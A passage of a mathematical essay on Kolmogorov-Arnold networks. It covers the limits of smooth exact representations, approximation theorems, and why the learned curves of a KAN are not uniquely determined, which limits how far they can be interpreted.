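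Kolmogorov soon proved Vitushkin's results by counting. *Interpolation and Superpositions of Multivariate Continuous Functions* (Marchenkov, 2013) reached them by interpolation instead. For the counting proof, divide the unit square into $m\times m$ cells and put a small smooth bump in each one, pointing up or down. If no slope may exceed 1, the bumps can be $\tfrac{1}{4m}$ high. There are $2^{m^2}$ patterns, and any two of them differ by $\tfrac{1}{2m}$ at the centre of some cell.

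If no edge function in a KAN with a fixed layout has a slope above some limit $L$, each function's curve can be divided into about $L/\delta$ steps, each so short that the curve changes by at most $\delta$. Noting whether the curve goes up, goes down or stays level in each step records it with an error of about $\delta$. Because the slopes are bounded, errors of this size on all the edges change the network's output by at most a constant times $\delta$. To tell the bump patterns apart, $\delta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/m$, so the network can produce at most about $2^{Cm}$ of the patterns, where $C$ depends on the layout and on $L$.

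For any $C$, $m^2$ exceeds $Cm$ once $m$ exceeds $C$. If $C$ is 1,000, there are more patterns than the network can produce when $m$ exceeds 1,000. Extra layers and nodes increase $C$, but the exponent stays proportional to $m$, so a deeper network still can't produce every pattern when $m$ is large enough.

This shows only that each network misses some pattern, and a different network might produce it. To construct one function that none of them can compute, we list every finite layout together with every whole-number slope limit. We then add up finer and fainter patterns, choosing each so that the next network on the list cannot compute the sum, and making it faint enough not to undo the earlier choices. The infinite sum is still continuously differentiable, and no network on the list computes it.

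Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees an exact representation of this function. Fridman showed that the inner functions can have slopes that never exceed 1, but the outer functions must then have unbounded slopes, because the counting argument rules out bounded slopes in both the inner and outer functions.

The ratio in the theorem comes from the height of the bumps. If all derivatives up to order $q$ have to stay bounded, a bump on a cell of side $1/m$ can be only about $m^{-q}$ high. Patterns of bumps that differ by $\varepsilon$ can therefore have about $\varepsilon^{-n/q}$ cells, with the bump in each cell chosen independently. Cubic splines have two continuous derivatives, so their ratio is $\tfrac12$. For ten inputs, networks of cubic splines cannot exactly represent some functions with 19 continuous derivatives, because $10/19$ is above $\tfrac12$. With 20 derivatives the ratios are equal,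 and the theorem no longer applies.

### Inner functions fixed in advance

Formulas with finitely many continuously differentiable inner functions, the same for every target, cannot represent every analytic function, even when the outer functions can be any continuous functions. Vitushkin (1964) proved this in *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables*. Analytic functions have derivatives of every order and equal their own power series near each point, so even this much smoothness in the target is not enough. Gennadi Henkin added that the functions these formulas do represent are nowhere dense, meaning that arbitrarily close to any continuous function there is another that the formulas cannot approximate beyond a certain accuracy.

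Zooming in on a point shows roughly why. A smooth inner sum looks almost like a straight combination $ax+by$ on a small enough square, and sums of functions of a few fixed straight combinations have to satisfy strict conditions. For example, if $f(x,y)=g(x)+h(y)$, then the values of $f$ at two opposite corners of any rectangle add up to the same total as its values at the other two. The product $xy$ fails this on the unit square, where the totals are 1 and 0. Including more straight combinations leads to conditions with more points, but any finite number of combinations leaves some condition in force. (A full proof also has to deal with the slight curvature that remains.)

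A KAN avoids this difficulty because its inner functions can depend on the target. For example, it can compute $xy$ from $x+y$ and $x-y$ as $((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2)/4$. Every polynomial is a finite sum of powers of weighted sums of its variables, so every polynomial has an exact two-layer KAN with smooth curves. The 1954 theorem still applies to KANs, because its counting argument allows every curve in the network to depend on the target.

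### Irrelevant or relevant

Hecht-Nielsen connected Kolmogorov's theorem with neural networks in 1987. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks* that the theorem "is irrelevant", and they explained why in a longer memo of the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989). A network that learns from examples has to give sensible values between them and tolerate noise, which requires smooth functions. The theorem's inner functions are so rough that Poggio and Girosi compare them to hashing, which scrambles data into short codes.

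Poggio and Girosi also objected that learning usually means adjusting the parameters of units whose form is known beforehand, whereas in Kolmogorov's network the form of the outer function depends on the target. Recording that outer function takes at least as many bits as recording the target itself. They concluded that a usable exact representation "seems hopeless", but they pointed to then-recent proofs that ordinary networks, even with one hidden layer, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

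Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that a network only needs to approximate its target, and that Kolmogorov's own construction can provide the approximation. The theorem's rough functions are limits of smooth ones, so one can stop the construction at a finite stage. At that stage the functions need the right values only on finitely many intervals, which correspond to the sides of the blocks. Between the intervals they can take almost any values that are not too large. Sums of shifted and stretched copies of an S-shaped curve can approximate these step-like functions as closely as one likes. Kurkova thus showed that a network of ordinary smooth units with adjustable parameters can approximate any continuous function to within any tolerance.

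This answers the smoothness objection, at least on whether a suitable network exists, but the storage problem returns in the size of the network. Kurkova estimated $nm(m+1)$ units in one hidden layer and $m^2(m+1)^n$ in the next, where $m$ depends on the accuracy required and on how fast the target varies. For $m=21$, two inputs require 924 and 213,444 units, and ten inputs require 4,620 and about 12 quadrillion. Kurkova acknowledged that other proofs needed only one hidden layer, but defended the approach through Kolmogorov's theorem as a direct construction in which one can count the units and see which properties of the target increase their number.

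So Girosi and Poggio were right that the exact formula is useless as a design for a learning network, and Kurkova was right that its construction can still produce approximations. But neither point gives much hope of interpreting the resulting network, because a smooth approximation of a staircase function still encodes the input's location, and a quadrillion units are too many to inspect.

### A better-behaved outer function

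In *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, Schmidt-Hieber discusses the outer function, which can vary wildly even when the target function is smooth. A simplified version of the theorem illustrates this. Interleaving the binary digits of two inputs gives a single number $s$ that determines both. Any target function can therefore be written as a single outer function of $s$, although the inner functions are discontinuous.

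Even for a target as smooth as $x_2$, the outer function has infinitely many jumps. When $s$ is just below $\tfrac12$, its binary expansion begins $0.0111\dots$, and separating the digits gives an $x_1$ near $\tfrac12$ and an $x_2$ near 1. At $s=\tfrac12=0.1000\dots$, separating them gives $x_1=\tfrac12$ and $x_2=0$, so the outer function drops from 1 to 0. It also drops from $\tfrac12$ to 0 at $s=\tfrac18$.

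Schmidt-Hieber fixes this by doubling each binary digit and reading the result in base 3. The two neighbouring addresses become $0.0222\dots$ and $0.2000\dots$ in base 3, which are $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. No input has an address between them, so the outer function can go continuously from 1 to 0 over that interval. All the addresses now lie in the Cantor set, the numbers that can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. Inputs that are far apart no longer have nearly equal addresses, and a continuous target has a continuous outer function.

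Some smoothness also carries over. If the target is Hölder continuous with exponent $\beta$, then the outer function is Hölder continuous with exponent

$$\frac{\beta\,\ln 2}{n\,\ln 3}.$$

For a Lipschitz target, where $\beta=1$, this exponent is 0.32 with two inputs and 0.063 with ten. Halving the possible change in the outer function requires a step in the address that is 9 times smaller with two inputs and 59,049 times smaller with ten. The exponent cannot be improved even for the simplest targets, such as a single coordinate, so any smoothness the target has beyond Lipschitz does not carry over to the outer function.

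This version has only one outer function and rescaled copies of one inner function, but neither is simple, because the inner function is discontinuous and the outer one still acts on addresses. The repair also doesn't reduce the number of parameters to store. Schmidt-Hieber notes that standard methods need on the order of $m^n$ parameters to approximate a Lipschitz function to within $1/m$, and that the outer function on the Cantor set needs just as many. Kurkova's network needs more than $m^{n+4}$. He suggests reading the theorem as a deep network in which most layers approximate the inner function, which is very different from a network with one readable curve per connection.

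### What depth and structure can do

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's curves "can be non-smooth and even fractal" and that machine learning researchers had more or less given up on it for this reason. They reply that a network need not keep to two layers and $2n+1$ hidden nodes. Like physicists, they also care more about typical cases than the worst case, and they argue that most functions in science are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they combine a few simple steps, each involving only a few quantities.

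One can make their reply stronger than they do. The function that defeats every network in the counting argument contains patterns at infinitely many scales, all chosen for the sole purpose of defeating networks. A textbook formula is at the opposite extreme. It is already a short list of steps, and a KAN can carry out each of them. Powers, sines and exponentials are functions of one variable, and squares take care of multiplication. For division of positive numbers, Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, a doctoral thesis by one of the designers of KANs, gives

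$$\frac{x}{y}=\exp(\ln x-\ln y).$$

A KAN with enough layers to match a formula's nesting can therefore represent any formula built from these operations exactly, and its curves are smooth wherever the formula's steps are smooth. Vitushkin's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that some functions have no exact KAN with smooth curves.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the value of depth with

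$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\exp\bigl(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2)\bigr).$$

A [4,2,1,1] KAN computes it exactly. The first layer squares the four inputs and adds them in pairs to give $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_3^2+x_4^2$. The second layer takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. For the inputs 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the first-layer sums are 1 and 0.25, their sines add up to 1.089, and the output is 2.971. Four of the network's eleven edges are zero, and the other seven are familiar curves.

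A smooth exact representation with two layers may not exist. Wang tests this by training KANs on a slightly rescaled version of the function, with 3,000 random training points and a grid that grows from 3 to 50 intervals. The [4,2,1,1] network learns smooth curves. A [4,9,1] network, which has the shape the theorem gives for four inputs, learns highly oscillatory curves on some of its 45 edges. It also has larger errors, and at large grid sizes it begins to overfit, doing much better on the training points than on new ones.

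The experiment doesn't prove that two layers force rough curves, since training can miss a smooth solution. A two-layer network with smooth curves can also approximate this function to any accuracy if it has enough hidden nodes. The third layer lets the network follow the steps of the formula, so it needs only seven simple curves, but Wang already knew the formula when choosing the depth.

### An approximation theorem that assumes a smooth network

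Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about accuracy. Suppose that some KAN computes $f$ exactly, and that all its edge functions have $k+1$ continuous derivatives. Replace these by splines of order $k$ on $G$ intervals. Then, for suitable splines and every $m$ from 0 to $k$,

$$\|f-f_G\|_{C^m}\le C\,G^{-k-1+m},$$

where $f_G$ is the function that the spline network computes. The left side is the largest error in the values of the function and in its derivatives up to order $m$. For cubic splines, $k=3$, and the error in the values is at most $CG^{-4}$. Doubling the grid size makes this bound 16 times smaller. The bound for the slopes, with $m=1$, becomes 8 times smaller.

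The proof replaces the layers with spline approximations one at a time. Standard spline theory bounds the error from approximating each curve, and the smoothness of the remaining layers stops that error from growing by more than a constant factor. The total error is a sum with one term per layer.

The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, so *KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* claims that KANs beat the curse of dimensionality when the assumption holds. For functions of ten variables with four bounded derivatives, the counting argument gives about $\varepsilon^{-10/4}$ free choices, or ten billion for an error of 0.0001. The KAN bound reaches the same error with about ten intervals per curve, if we ignore the constants. Both results can be true only if the assumption limits the theorem to a very special part of this family of functions.

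A user who has data but no formula doesn't know whether the target is one of these functions. Wang calls the assumption "a strong one" and cautions against expecting the same scaling in every application of machine learning. Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, points out that the result covers only functions that have a smooth KAN representation, so it does not show that KANs can approximate every continuous function.

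The constant $C$ can also be very large. It depends on the representation, and Liu and colleagues leave its dependence on the number of inputs to future work. The error of a cubic spline grows with the curve's fourth derivative, which is 2.56 million times as large for $\sin(40x)$ as for $\sin x$. The curve $\sin(40x)$ is smooth and satisfies the assumption, but it needs a grid 40 times as fine for the same accuracy.

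When a target function can be computed by a small network of simple curves, the theorem gives good reason to hope for readable components. A spline network with the same layout can match the original curves as closely as one likes, in both value and slope. However, the theorem proves only that suitable splines exist. Training may not find them, and other sets of curves may compute the same function.

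### Smooth curves for every target

Two recent results drop the assumption about the target. Song and colleagues keep Kolmogorov's two-layer structure but approximate the target instead of representing it exactly. Their inner and outer functions have two continuous derivatives, and the number of outer functions, $N$, grows with the accuracy required. For a target that is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$, the error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-\alpha}$. In tests on functions of two to nine variables, with $N$ up to 1,024, the errors fell at about the predicted rate.

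The curves are mathematically smooth, but they look like staircases. With five inputs and $N=32$, each inner function climbs by 0.03125 over each block and the gap beside it. All but about 0.000000026 of this climb happens in the gap, which takes up one thirty-second of the distance. A larger $N$ makes the climbs steeper, and more inputs make the steps flatter. Song and colleagues see this as a natural consequence of encoding many dimensions in one.

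Most of the 32 outer functions pass through about 39 million sampled values of the target, one for each whole or partial block. For a Lipschitz target, the guaranteed error is still 0.77 times the Lipschitz constant. Increasing $N$ to 1,024 reduces this factor to 0.024, but each outer function then needs about $10^{15}$ samples. The tests were feasible on a laptop because the program could evaluate the known target at any point, which a network learning from a fixed dataset cannot do. The construction settles an open question about smoothness, but its components are many and complicated, and a reader would learn nothing about the target from them.

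Igelnik and Parikh claimed that the derivatives of the curves in their 2003 spline network stay bounded as $N$ grows and concluded that the number of parameters need not depend on the number of inputs. Song and colleagues show that the bound cannot hold, because the derivatives grow rapidly in the narrow gaps.

Ismailov asks instead which edge functions make KANs universal, that is, able to approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Suppose each edge function is either a straight line or one fixed continuous curve. With no limit on depth, these networks are universal exactly when the fixed curve is not a straight line. With two hidden layers, they are universal exactly when it is not a polynomial.

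If the curve is not a polynomial, the proof turns an ordinary MLP into a KAN. For a polynomial curve, it combines shifted copies of the curve to obtain $t^2$, uses squares to multiply, and so builds every polynomial in the inputs. These polynomials can approximate any continuous function. Spline KANs are therefore universal even with a spline degree and grid fixed in advance, and extra accuracy comes from more nodes and layers instead of finer curves.

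Every component in these networks can be extremely simple. If the fixed curve is not a polynomial, it is enough to combine it with five straight lines: $0$, $1$, $t$, $-t$ and $t/2$. But the proof gives no limit on the size of the network, and its constructions can be very long. To multiply a number by 0.372, correct to three decimals, the construction halves it ten times and adds up 381 copies of the result. A reader could understand each of these edges at a glance and still not know what the network does.

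Wang gives a more compact conversion, in which a KAN with the same width, at most twice the depth and only two grid intervals per curve can reproduce any MLP built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each curve in the KAN is a straight line or a line with one bend, and reading the KAN is the same task as reading the MLP. Wang also transfers to KANs the known result that very deep MLPs can reach a given accuracy with fewer parameters than classical methods. The number of parameters still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the reduction relies on parameters too precise to store in a fixed number of bits.

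A spline KAN of shape $[n,2n+1,1]$ can approximate every continuous function of $n$ inputs. This follows from Kolmogorov's theorem, because splines on a fine enough grid can follow any continuous curve closely, including the theorem's staircases. The theorem gives no rate, though. The number of curves stays fixed while the grid grows, and by Schmidt-Hieber's estimate, a Lipschitz function of ten inputs needs on the order of ten billion parameters for an error of 0.1, or more than 40 million for each of the network's 231 edges. Ismailov's networks keep the grid fixed and add edges instead. For an arbitrary continuous target, one must therefore accept either a few extremely complicated curves or an enormous number of simple ones. A network with only a few simple curves is possible only if the target already has that structure.

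## Whether the components are uniquely determined

If a network with a few simple curves can represent a target function, several such networks usually can, and their curves can look quite different.

### Changes that leave the function alone

A KAN with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_q g_q(s_q),\qquad s_q=\sum_p\psi_{q,p}(x_p),$$

where the $\psi_{q,p}$ are the inner curves and each hidden node has one outer curve $g_q$. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, ask how far $f$ determines these curves. (Their first author is Wei Liu, not the Ziming Liu who led the design of KANs.)

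Adding constants to a node's inner curves doesn't change the network's output if the outer curve subtracts them again. Neither does multiplying all of a node's inner curves by a nonzero number $a$, if the outer curve first divides by $a$. If $a$ is negative, this flips the inner curves upside down and the outer curve left to right. Statisticians usually remove the shifts by centring, which means requiring every curve to average zero. Liu, Chatzi and Lai show that centring doesn't make the curves unique, even if we ignore the order of the hidden nodes, because a rescaled curve still averages zero.

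In *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026) prove that reordering the nodes within any hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, whatever formula the edges use. A layer of five nodes has 120 possible orders. A person can easily ignore the order, but a program that compares trained KANs has to account for it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a network that takes the parameters of other KANs as its input and ignores the order of their nodes. It did better on all their tasks than baselines that ignored the KANs' structure.

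With only one input, we have far more freedom in choosing the components. If $f(x)=g(\psi(x))$, we can apply any strictly monotone continuous function (one that always rises or always falls) to $\psi$ and undo it in $g$. Between 0 and 1, for instance, $x^6$ is both the cube of $x^2$ and the square of $x^3$. Networks with several inputs can contain the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues fitted a KAN to the formula $\arcsin(a/n)$ from a physics textbook, and their most accurate pruned network had the shape [2,1,1,1,1,1]. After the two inputs are added, four curves act one after another on a single number, and only their combined effect determines the output. We could use any rising curves for the first three and still choose the last to give the right answer.

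Terms can also move between hidden nodes without changing the network's output. When two nodes both have the identity as their outer curve, the network adds their inner curves, so the output depends only on the total for each input. The function $2x$ could appear as $x$ plus $x$, or as $x+\sin(20x)$ plus $x-\sin(20x)$. Someone who plots the second pair of curves separately might well try to explain the oscillations, even though they cancel in the sum.

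### One hidden node

With a single hidden node and at least two inputs, Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that shifts and rescalings are the only freedom. Suppose that

$$g\bigl(\psi_1(x_1)+\dots+\psi_n(x_n)\bigr)=\tilde g\bigl(\tilde\psi_1(x_1)+\dots+\tilde\psi_n(x_n)\bigr)$$

for almost all inputs. All the curves are continuous, at least two of the $\psi_p$ are not constant, and both outer curves are strictly monotone over the hidden values that occur. Then there are constants $a\neq0$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ with

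$$\tilde\psi_p=a\,\psi_p+b_p,\qquad \tilde g(u)=g\!\left(\frac{u-b_1-\dots-b_n}{a}\right).$$

Centring makes every $b_p$ zero. If we also scale the inner curves so that their mean squares add up to 1, then $a$ must be 1 or −1.

The proof uses monotonicity to undo $\tilde g$, so that the new hidden value becomes a function $h$ of the old one. Each new inner curve is then a function $A_p$ of the old inner curve for the same input. For two inputs, writing $u$ and $v$ for the old inner values, this gives

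$$h(u+v)=A_1(u)+A_2(v).$$

If $u$ increases by some amount and $v$ decreases by the same amount, the left side doesn't change, so $A_1$ increases by exactly as much as $A_2$ decreases. The decrease in $A_2$ doesn't depend on the starting value of $u$, so $A_1$ must rise equally over equal steps, and a continuous function that does this is a straight line. The argument fails with one input because there is no $v$ to lower.

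The function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ on a [2,1,1] KAN meets the conditions. Any other [2,1,1] KAN that computes it with a monotone last curve must therefore contain a sine and a parabola, up to shifts and rescalings, which helps anyone trying to interpret the network. But the theorem only compares networks with one hidden node, and a [2,5,1] KAN could compute the same function with other curves.

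Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave the case of several hidden nodes open. They write that an extension to that case would have to rule out affine relations among the hidden sums, meaning that no weighted combination of the sums is constant. The example of multiplication shows that the extension would also need another condition.

### Three ways to multiply

The difference of squares from earlier is only one of several exact ways for a KAN to compute a product. Here it is with two others:

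$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2,$$

$$xy=\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2),$$

$$xy=\exp(\ln x+\ln y)\quad\text{for positive }x\text{ and }y.$$

The difference of squares has two hidden nodes, and all four inner curves are straight lines. The version with $x^2+y^2$ also has two hidden nodes, but $x$ enters one through a line and the other through a parabola. The logarithmic version has one hidden node and uses no lines or parabolas.

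Liu and colleagues present two different two-node networks for multiplication in the same paper. The one they construct by hand uses the difference of squares. The other, which they get by training a [2,5,1] KAN on $xy$ and pruning it to two hidden nodes, uses $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2+y^2$. Both networks are valid, and someone who knew only one of them could not have predicted the other.

Even the difference of squares is only one member of a family. For any nonzero $a$ and $b$,

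$$xy=\frac{(ax+by)^2-(ax-by)^2}{4ab}.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the hidden nodes hold $x+2y$ and $x-2y$. Only the curves for $y$ become steeper, so this isn't a rescaling of a node. A reader who measured importance by steepness would conclude that $y$ matters twice as much as $x$, even though the function is symmetric in $x$ and $y$. The two hidden sums have no affine relation, so ruling out such relations isn't enough to make several nodes identifiable.

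Statisticians call a network whose inner curves are all straight lines an additive index model. Each hidden node has a direction, the list of slopes of its inner lines. *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models* (Yuan, 2011) shows that the model is identifiable if the directions are linearly independent and at most one outer curve is quadratic. When several outer curves are quadratic, $f$ still determines the other outer curves and their directions, but not the quadratic ones. A product needs two quadratic outer curves, one more than the conditions allow.

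Linear independence is also a demanding requirement, since it allows no more hidden nodes than inputs, while the layout in Kolmogorov's theorem has $2n+1$. *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* includes a known result that shows what can happen beyond this limit. *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) states that a polynomial of degree $k-1$ in two variables splits into one-variable polynomials along any $k$ directions, provided that no two are parallel. For $xy$, three directions will do, and one of endlessly many choices is

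$$xy=-\tfrac54(x+y)^2+2(x+2y)^2-\tfrac34(x+3y)^2.$$

A [2,5,1] KAN has five hidden nodes. If its inner functions are linear, each hidden node receives a sum $ax + by$ with direction $(a, b)$. Five such nodes are enough to compute any polynomial in $x$ and $y$ of degree up to four, whichever five distinct directions we choose.

The trained network with $x^2+y^2$ has yet another freedom. The node that holds this sum has a straight line, $-\tfrac12s$, as its outer curve, and such a node can absorb any multiple of another node's sum. For example,

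$$xy=\Bigl[\tfrac12(x+y)^2-(x+y)\Bigr]-\tfrac12\Bigl[(x^2-2x)+(y^2-2y)\Bigr].$$

Between 0 and 1, the old inner curve $x^2$ rises from 0 to 1, while its replacement $x^2-2x$ falls from 0 to −1. The outer curve of the node that holds $x+y$ used to rise throughout but now falls before it rises, and both changes remain after centring.

If we only need an approximation, we can choose even the type of curve. Ismailov's universality theorem lets us fix the one nonlinear curve before we know the target function. Networks built from sines and networks built from exponentials can both approximate the same function as closely as we like.

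### What a plotted edge shows

Flipping the signs of the inner curves in the logarithmic version gives $xy=\exp(-s)$ with $s=-\ln x-\ln y$. The curve for $x$ now falls from 0.693 at $x=0.5$ to 0.511 at $x=0.6$. The outer curve $e^{-s}$ is also decreasing in $s$, so the output rises over the same interval, from 0.25 to 0.30 when $y=0.5$. Reading the plot for $x$ as the effect of $x$ on the output would therefore give the wrong direction.

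The chain rule gives the actual effect of a small change in an input:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}=\sum_q g_q'(s_q)\,\psi_{q,p}'(x_p).$$

A plot of an inner curve shows only $\psi_{q,p}'$, its own slope. The slope of the outer curve multiplies this, and it depends on $s_q$, which contains every input to the node. Then the contributions of all the hidden nodes add up. For the three ways to multiply, at $x=0.6$ and $y=0.5$, the calculation goes as follows:

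| Way of computing $xy$ | Hidden values | Contributions to the output | Contributions to the slope in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of squares | 1.1 and 0.1 | 0.3025 − 0.0025 | 0.55 − 0.05 |
| With $x^2+y^2$ | 1.1 and 0.61 | 0.605 − 0.305 | 1.1 − 0.6 |
| Logarithms | −1.204 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Every row gives an output of 0.30 and a slope of 0.5, because every row computes $xy$, whose slope in $x$ is $y$. The separate contributions differ between rows, so they describe how each network computes the function, not the function itself. If $y$ is −0.5 instead, raising $x$ lowers the product, but both curves for $x$ in the difference of squares are still the same rising straight line.

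In deeper networks an edge function doesn't even take an input as its argument. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on the distance formula

$$\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2},$$

and pruning left the shape [4,2,1,1]. The second layer squares differences, so one of its edges is a U-shaped function of $x_1-x_2$. The bottom of the U is where $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is at $x_1=0.3$ for one data point and at $x_1=0.7$ for another. Here the mixture has an obvious meaning. In general it is a sum of arbitrary curves, and a reader can interpret the plot of a second-layer edge only after working out what the number on its horizontal axis represents.

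To find the effect of an input on the output of a deep KAN, we multiply the slopes along each path from that input to the output, then add the products. A [2,5,5,1] KAN has 25 paths for each input. Each slope depends on the value that reaches that edge, so the input's effect is different at different data points.

The function doesn't determine the depth either. To add two velocities $u$ and $v$ in relativity, as fractions of the speed of light, one computes $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. The network that Liu and colleagues built by hand for this formula has five layers, and one of its edges takes the reciprocal of $1+uv$. After training and pruning they got two layers. They explain this with the identity

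$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v),$$

in which physicists call $\operatorname{artanh}u$ the rapidity. For $u=v=0.5$, both sides give 0.8. The explanation may well be right, but the identity needs one hidden node and the pruned network that they list has two, so its curves need not be the ones in the identity. Liu and colleagues also warn that such compact networks can make interpretation "subtle", because they squeeze information into fewer numbers than people find comfortable.

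### A good fit does not settle the curves

More data makes the network's predictions better without necessarily making its curves converge. Liu, Chatzi and Lai assume that the target is itself a KAN with one hidden layer, and that each of its curves has $r$ derivatives in a suitable sense. The spline KAN that fits $N$ noisy data points best then has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

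$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{2r/(2r+1)}.$$

The exponent is 4/5 for $r=2$ and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Liu, Chatzi and Lai show that the fitted curves don't always approach the true ones at this rate, even though splines on the prescribed grids can approximate each true curve to within this level of error.

The fitted functions can converge as the data grows even if the inner curves do not. Suppose the inputs lie between 0.1 and 1, where the logarithm is bounded, and the best fit to 1,000 data points contains $\ln x$, the best fit to 2,000 contains $-\ln x$, and the sign keeps alternating as more data is added. The fitted functions converge to $xy$, but the inner curves do not converge, and averaging them over many fits could produce a flat line. Multiplying the inner curves by a factor $a$ that grows forever would be a more obvious counterexample, but the theorem limits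 the size of the curves. A sign flip is allowed because it leaves their size unchanged.

For one hidden node, we could remove this ambiguity by requiring the curve for $x$ to rise on average. No sign convention would help in the family with $ax+by$ and $ax-by$, because successive fits could move gradually from $b=a$ to $b=2a$ and all predict equally well.

When the components are unique, they can be recovered from data. In *Dimension reduction and parameter estimation for additive index models*, Ruan and Yuan (2010) simulated 100 datasets of 200 observations. The output depended on a sine curve applied to a weighted sum of three inputs and, separately, on a binary variable. The three true weights were all 0.577, and their estimates averaged 0.575, 0.576 and 0.579. The inner curves are straight lines and Yuan's conditions hold, although the theorem for monotone outer curves does not apply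 because the sine curve rises and then falls.

### Additive models and correlated inputs

An additive model has none of these problems as long as we can vary each input while holding the others fixed. Real data may not include such variation, and then the effect of one input can be attributed to another that is correlated with it.

Statisticians call this concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define perfect concurvity as a set of curves, not all zero on the data, that have the same sum at every data point. Adding these curves to a fitted model changes its plots but shifts its predictions for the data only by a constant, which the model can subtract.

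Siems and colleagues give the example of a forecasting model with a daily cycle and a weekly cycle, each a sum of sine waves. A wave that repeats seven times a week also repeats once a day, so it can belong to either component. The software's default settings give the weekly cycle only three frequencies, which avoids this problem but makes the model too simple to fit well. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 frequencies for each cycle, the fit improved, but the two components contained large, rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out.

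Siems and colleagues also trained additive models on data in which the output was equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$ had no effect. When the inputs were independent, the models learned this from all 40 random starts. When $x_2$ was an exact copy of $x_1$, the models used both. Adding a penalty on the correlation between the outputs of the curves made each model select one of the two inputs, but because the inputs were identical, nothing favoured $x_1$. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9 instead, the penalised models selected $x_1$ more often.

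The components may not be unique even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In another test, $x_1$ was a random number with a symmetric distribution around zero, $x_2$ was its absolute value, and the output was $x_2$. These inputs have zero correlation, but a curve can turn $x_1$ into $x_2$. The outputs of the two learned curves had a correlation of 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it, with little loss of accuracy.

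The penalty makes the plots easier to read by favoring explanations that don't overlap, so the plots reflect a choice about presentation as much as a discovery. If two correlated inputs both have real straight-line effects, their true curves are also correlated, and a strong penalty would push the model away from those curves.

KANs have this problem even when their inputs are independent. The outer layer of a KAN is an additive model whose inputs are the hidden values, and these tend to be related because they are computed from the same inputs. For $x$ and $y$ spread evenly over the unit square, the correlation between $x+y$ and $x^2+y^2$ is 0.97. With noisy data, part of the effect in one node's outer curve can be moved to the other's with little change in the fit, much as with $x_1$ and its near copy.

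### Shifting the hidden layer

Hidden values can sometimes change without the outer curves having to change to compensate. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations*, considers an adversary who adds a number between $-C$ and $C$ to each of the $m$ hidden sums. The inner curves give each block of the input cube its own address, as Kolmogorov's do. Dzhenzher places the addresses more than $2C$ apart and makes the outer curve flat for a distance $C$ on either side of each address, so the shift doesn't change the outer curve's output.

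Up to $n$ of the $m$ nodes may again have the point between blocks, so the network's error is at most

$$\omega+\frac{n}{m-n}M,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of $f$ and $\omega$ is the most that $f$ can vary across a block. This is a weak guarantee for small networks. With two inputs and five hidden nodes, the second term alone is two thirds of $M$, and reducing it to 1% takes 202 nodes. Kolmogorov removes the remaining error in further rounds with finer blocks, but here the inner curves are fixed for one block size before anyone chooses $f$.

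One also has to know $C$ before building the inner curves, and their range grows with $C$, whereas Kolmogorov's own inner functions can stay between 0 and 1. With two inputs and ten blocks along each side, each node needs 100 addresses, so each hidden sum has to span about $200C$. With ten inputs, each node needs ten billion addresses, and the span is about 20 billion times $C$.

An earlier theorem by Dzhenzher and Michael Freedman is exact and allows more than shifts. It covers any countable list of continuous, reversible distortions of the inner functions, but each distortion needs a new outer function. *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) extends this to targets that jump or have no upper limit, but does not give a way to compute the outer function. The paper goes too far in presenting the result as a guarantee of robustness for KANs, because a trained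 KAN keeps its old outer curves when its hidden layer is disturbed, and its inner curves are not the specially prepared ones in the theorem. The result is discouraging for uniqueness, since the same target has an exact formula with every distorted version of the inner functions on the list.

### What normalisation and sparsity can fix

Centring the curves removes the freedom to shift them, and fixing the size of each node's inner curves removes the freedom to rescale them, except for the sign. Simple conventions can then fix the signs and the order of the nodes. When several curves are applied one after another to a single number, we can merge them into one. Even after these steps, parts of the function can still be moved between nodes, and different pairs of squares can still represent the same function.

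If a node's outer curve is almost zero, its inner curves can have nearly any shape without affecting the output. Sparsity penalties help remove these surplus nodes. Ruan and Yuan fix the length of each node's direction at 1 and use a penalty that makes some outer curves exactly zero. Liu and colleagues penalise the average absolute output of every edge in a KAN, and add an entropy term that is small when a few edges produce most of a layer's output. They delete the weak nodes after training.

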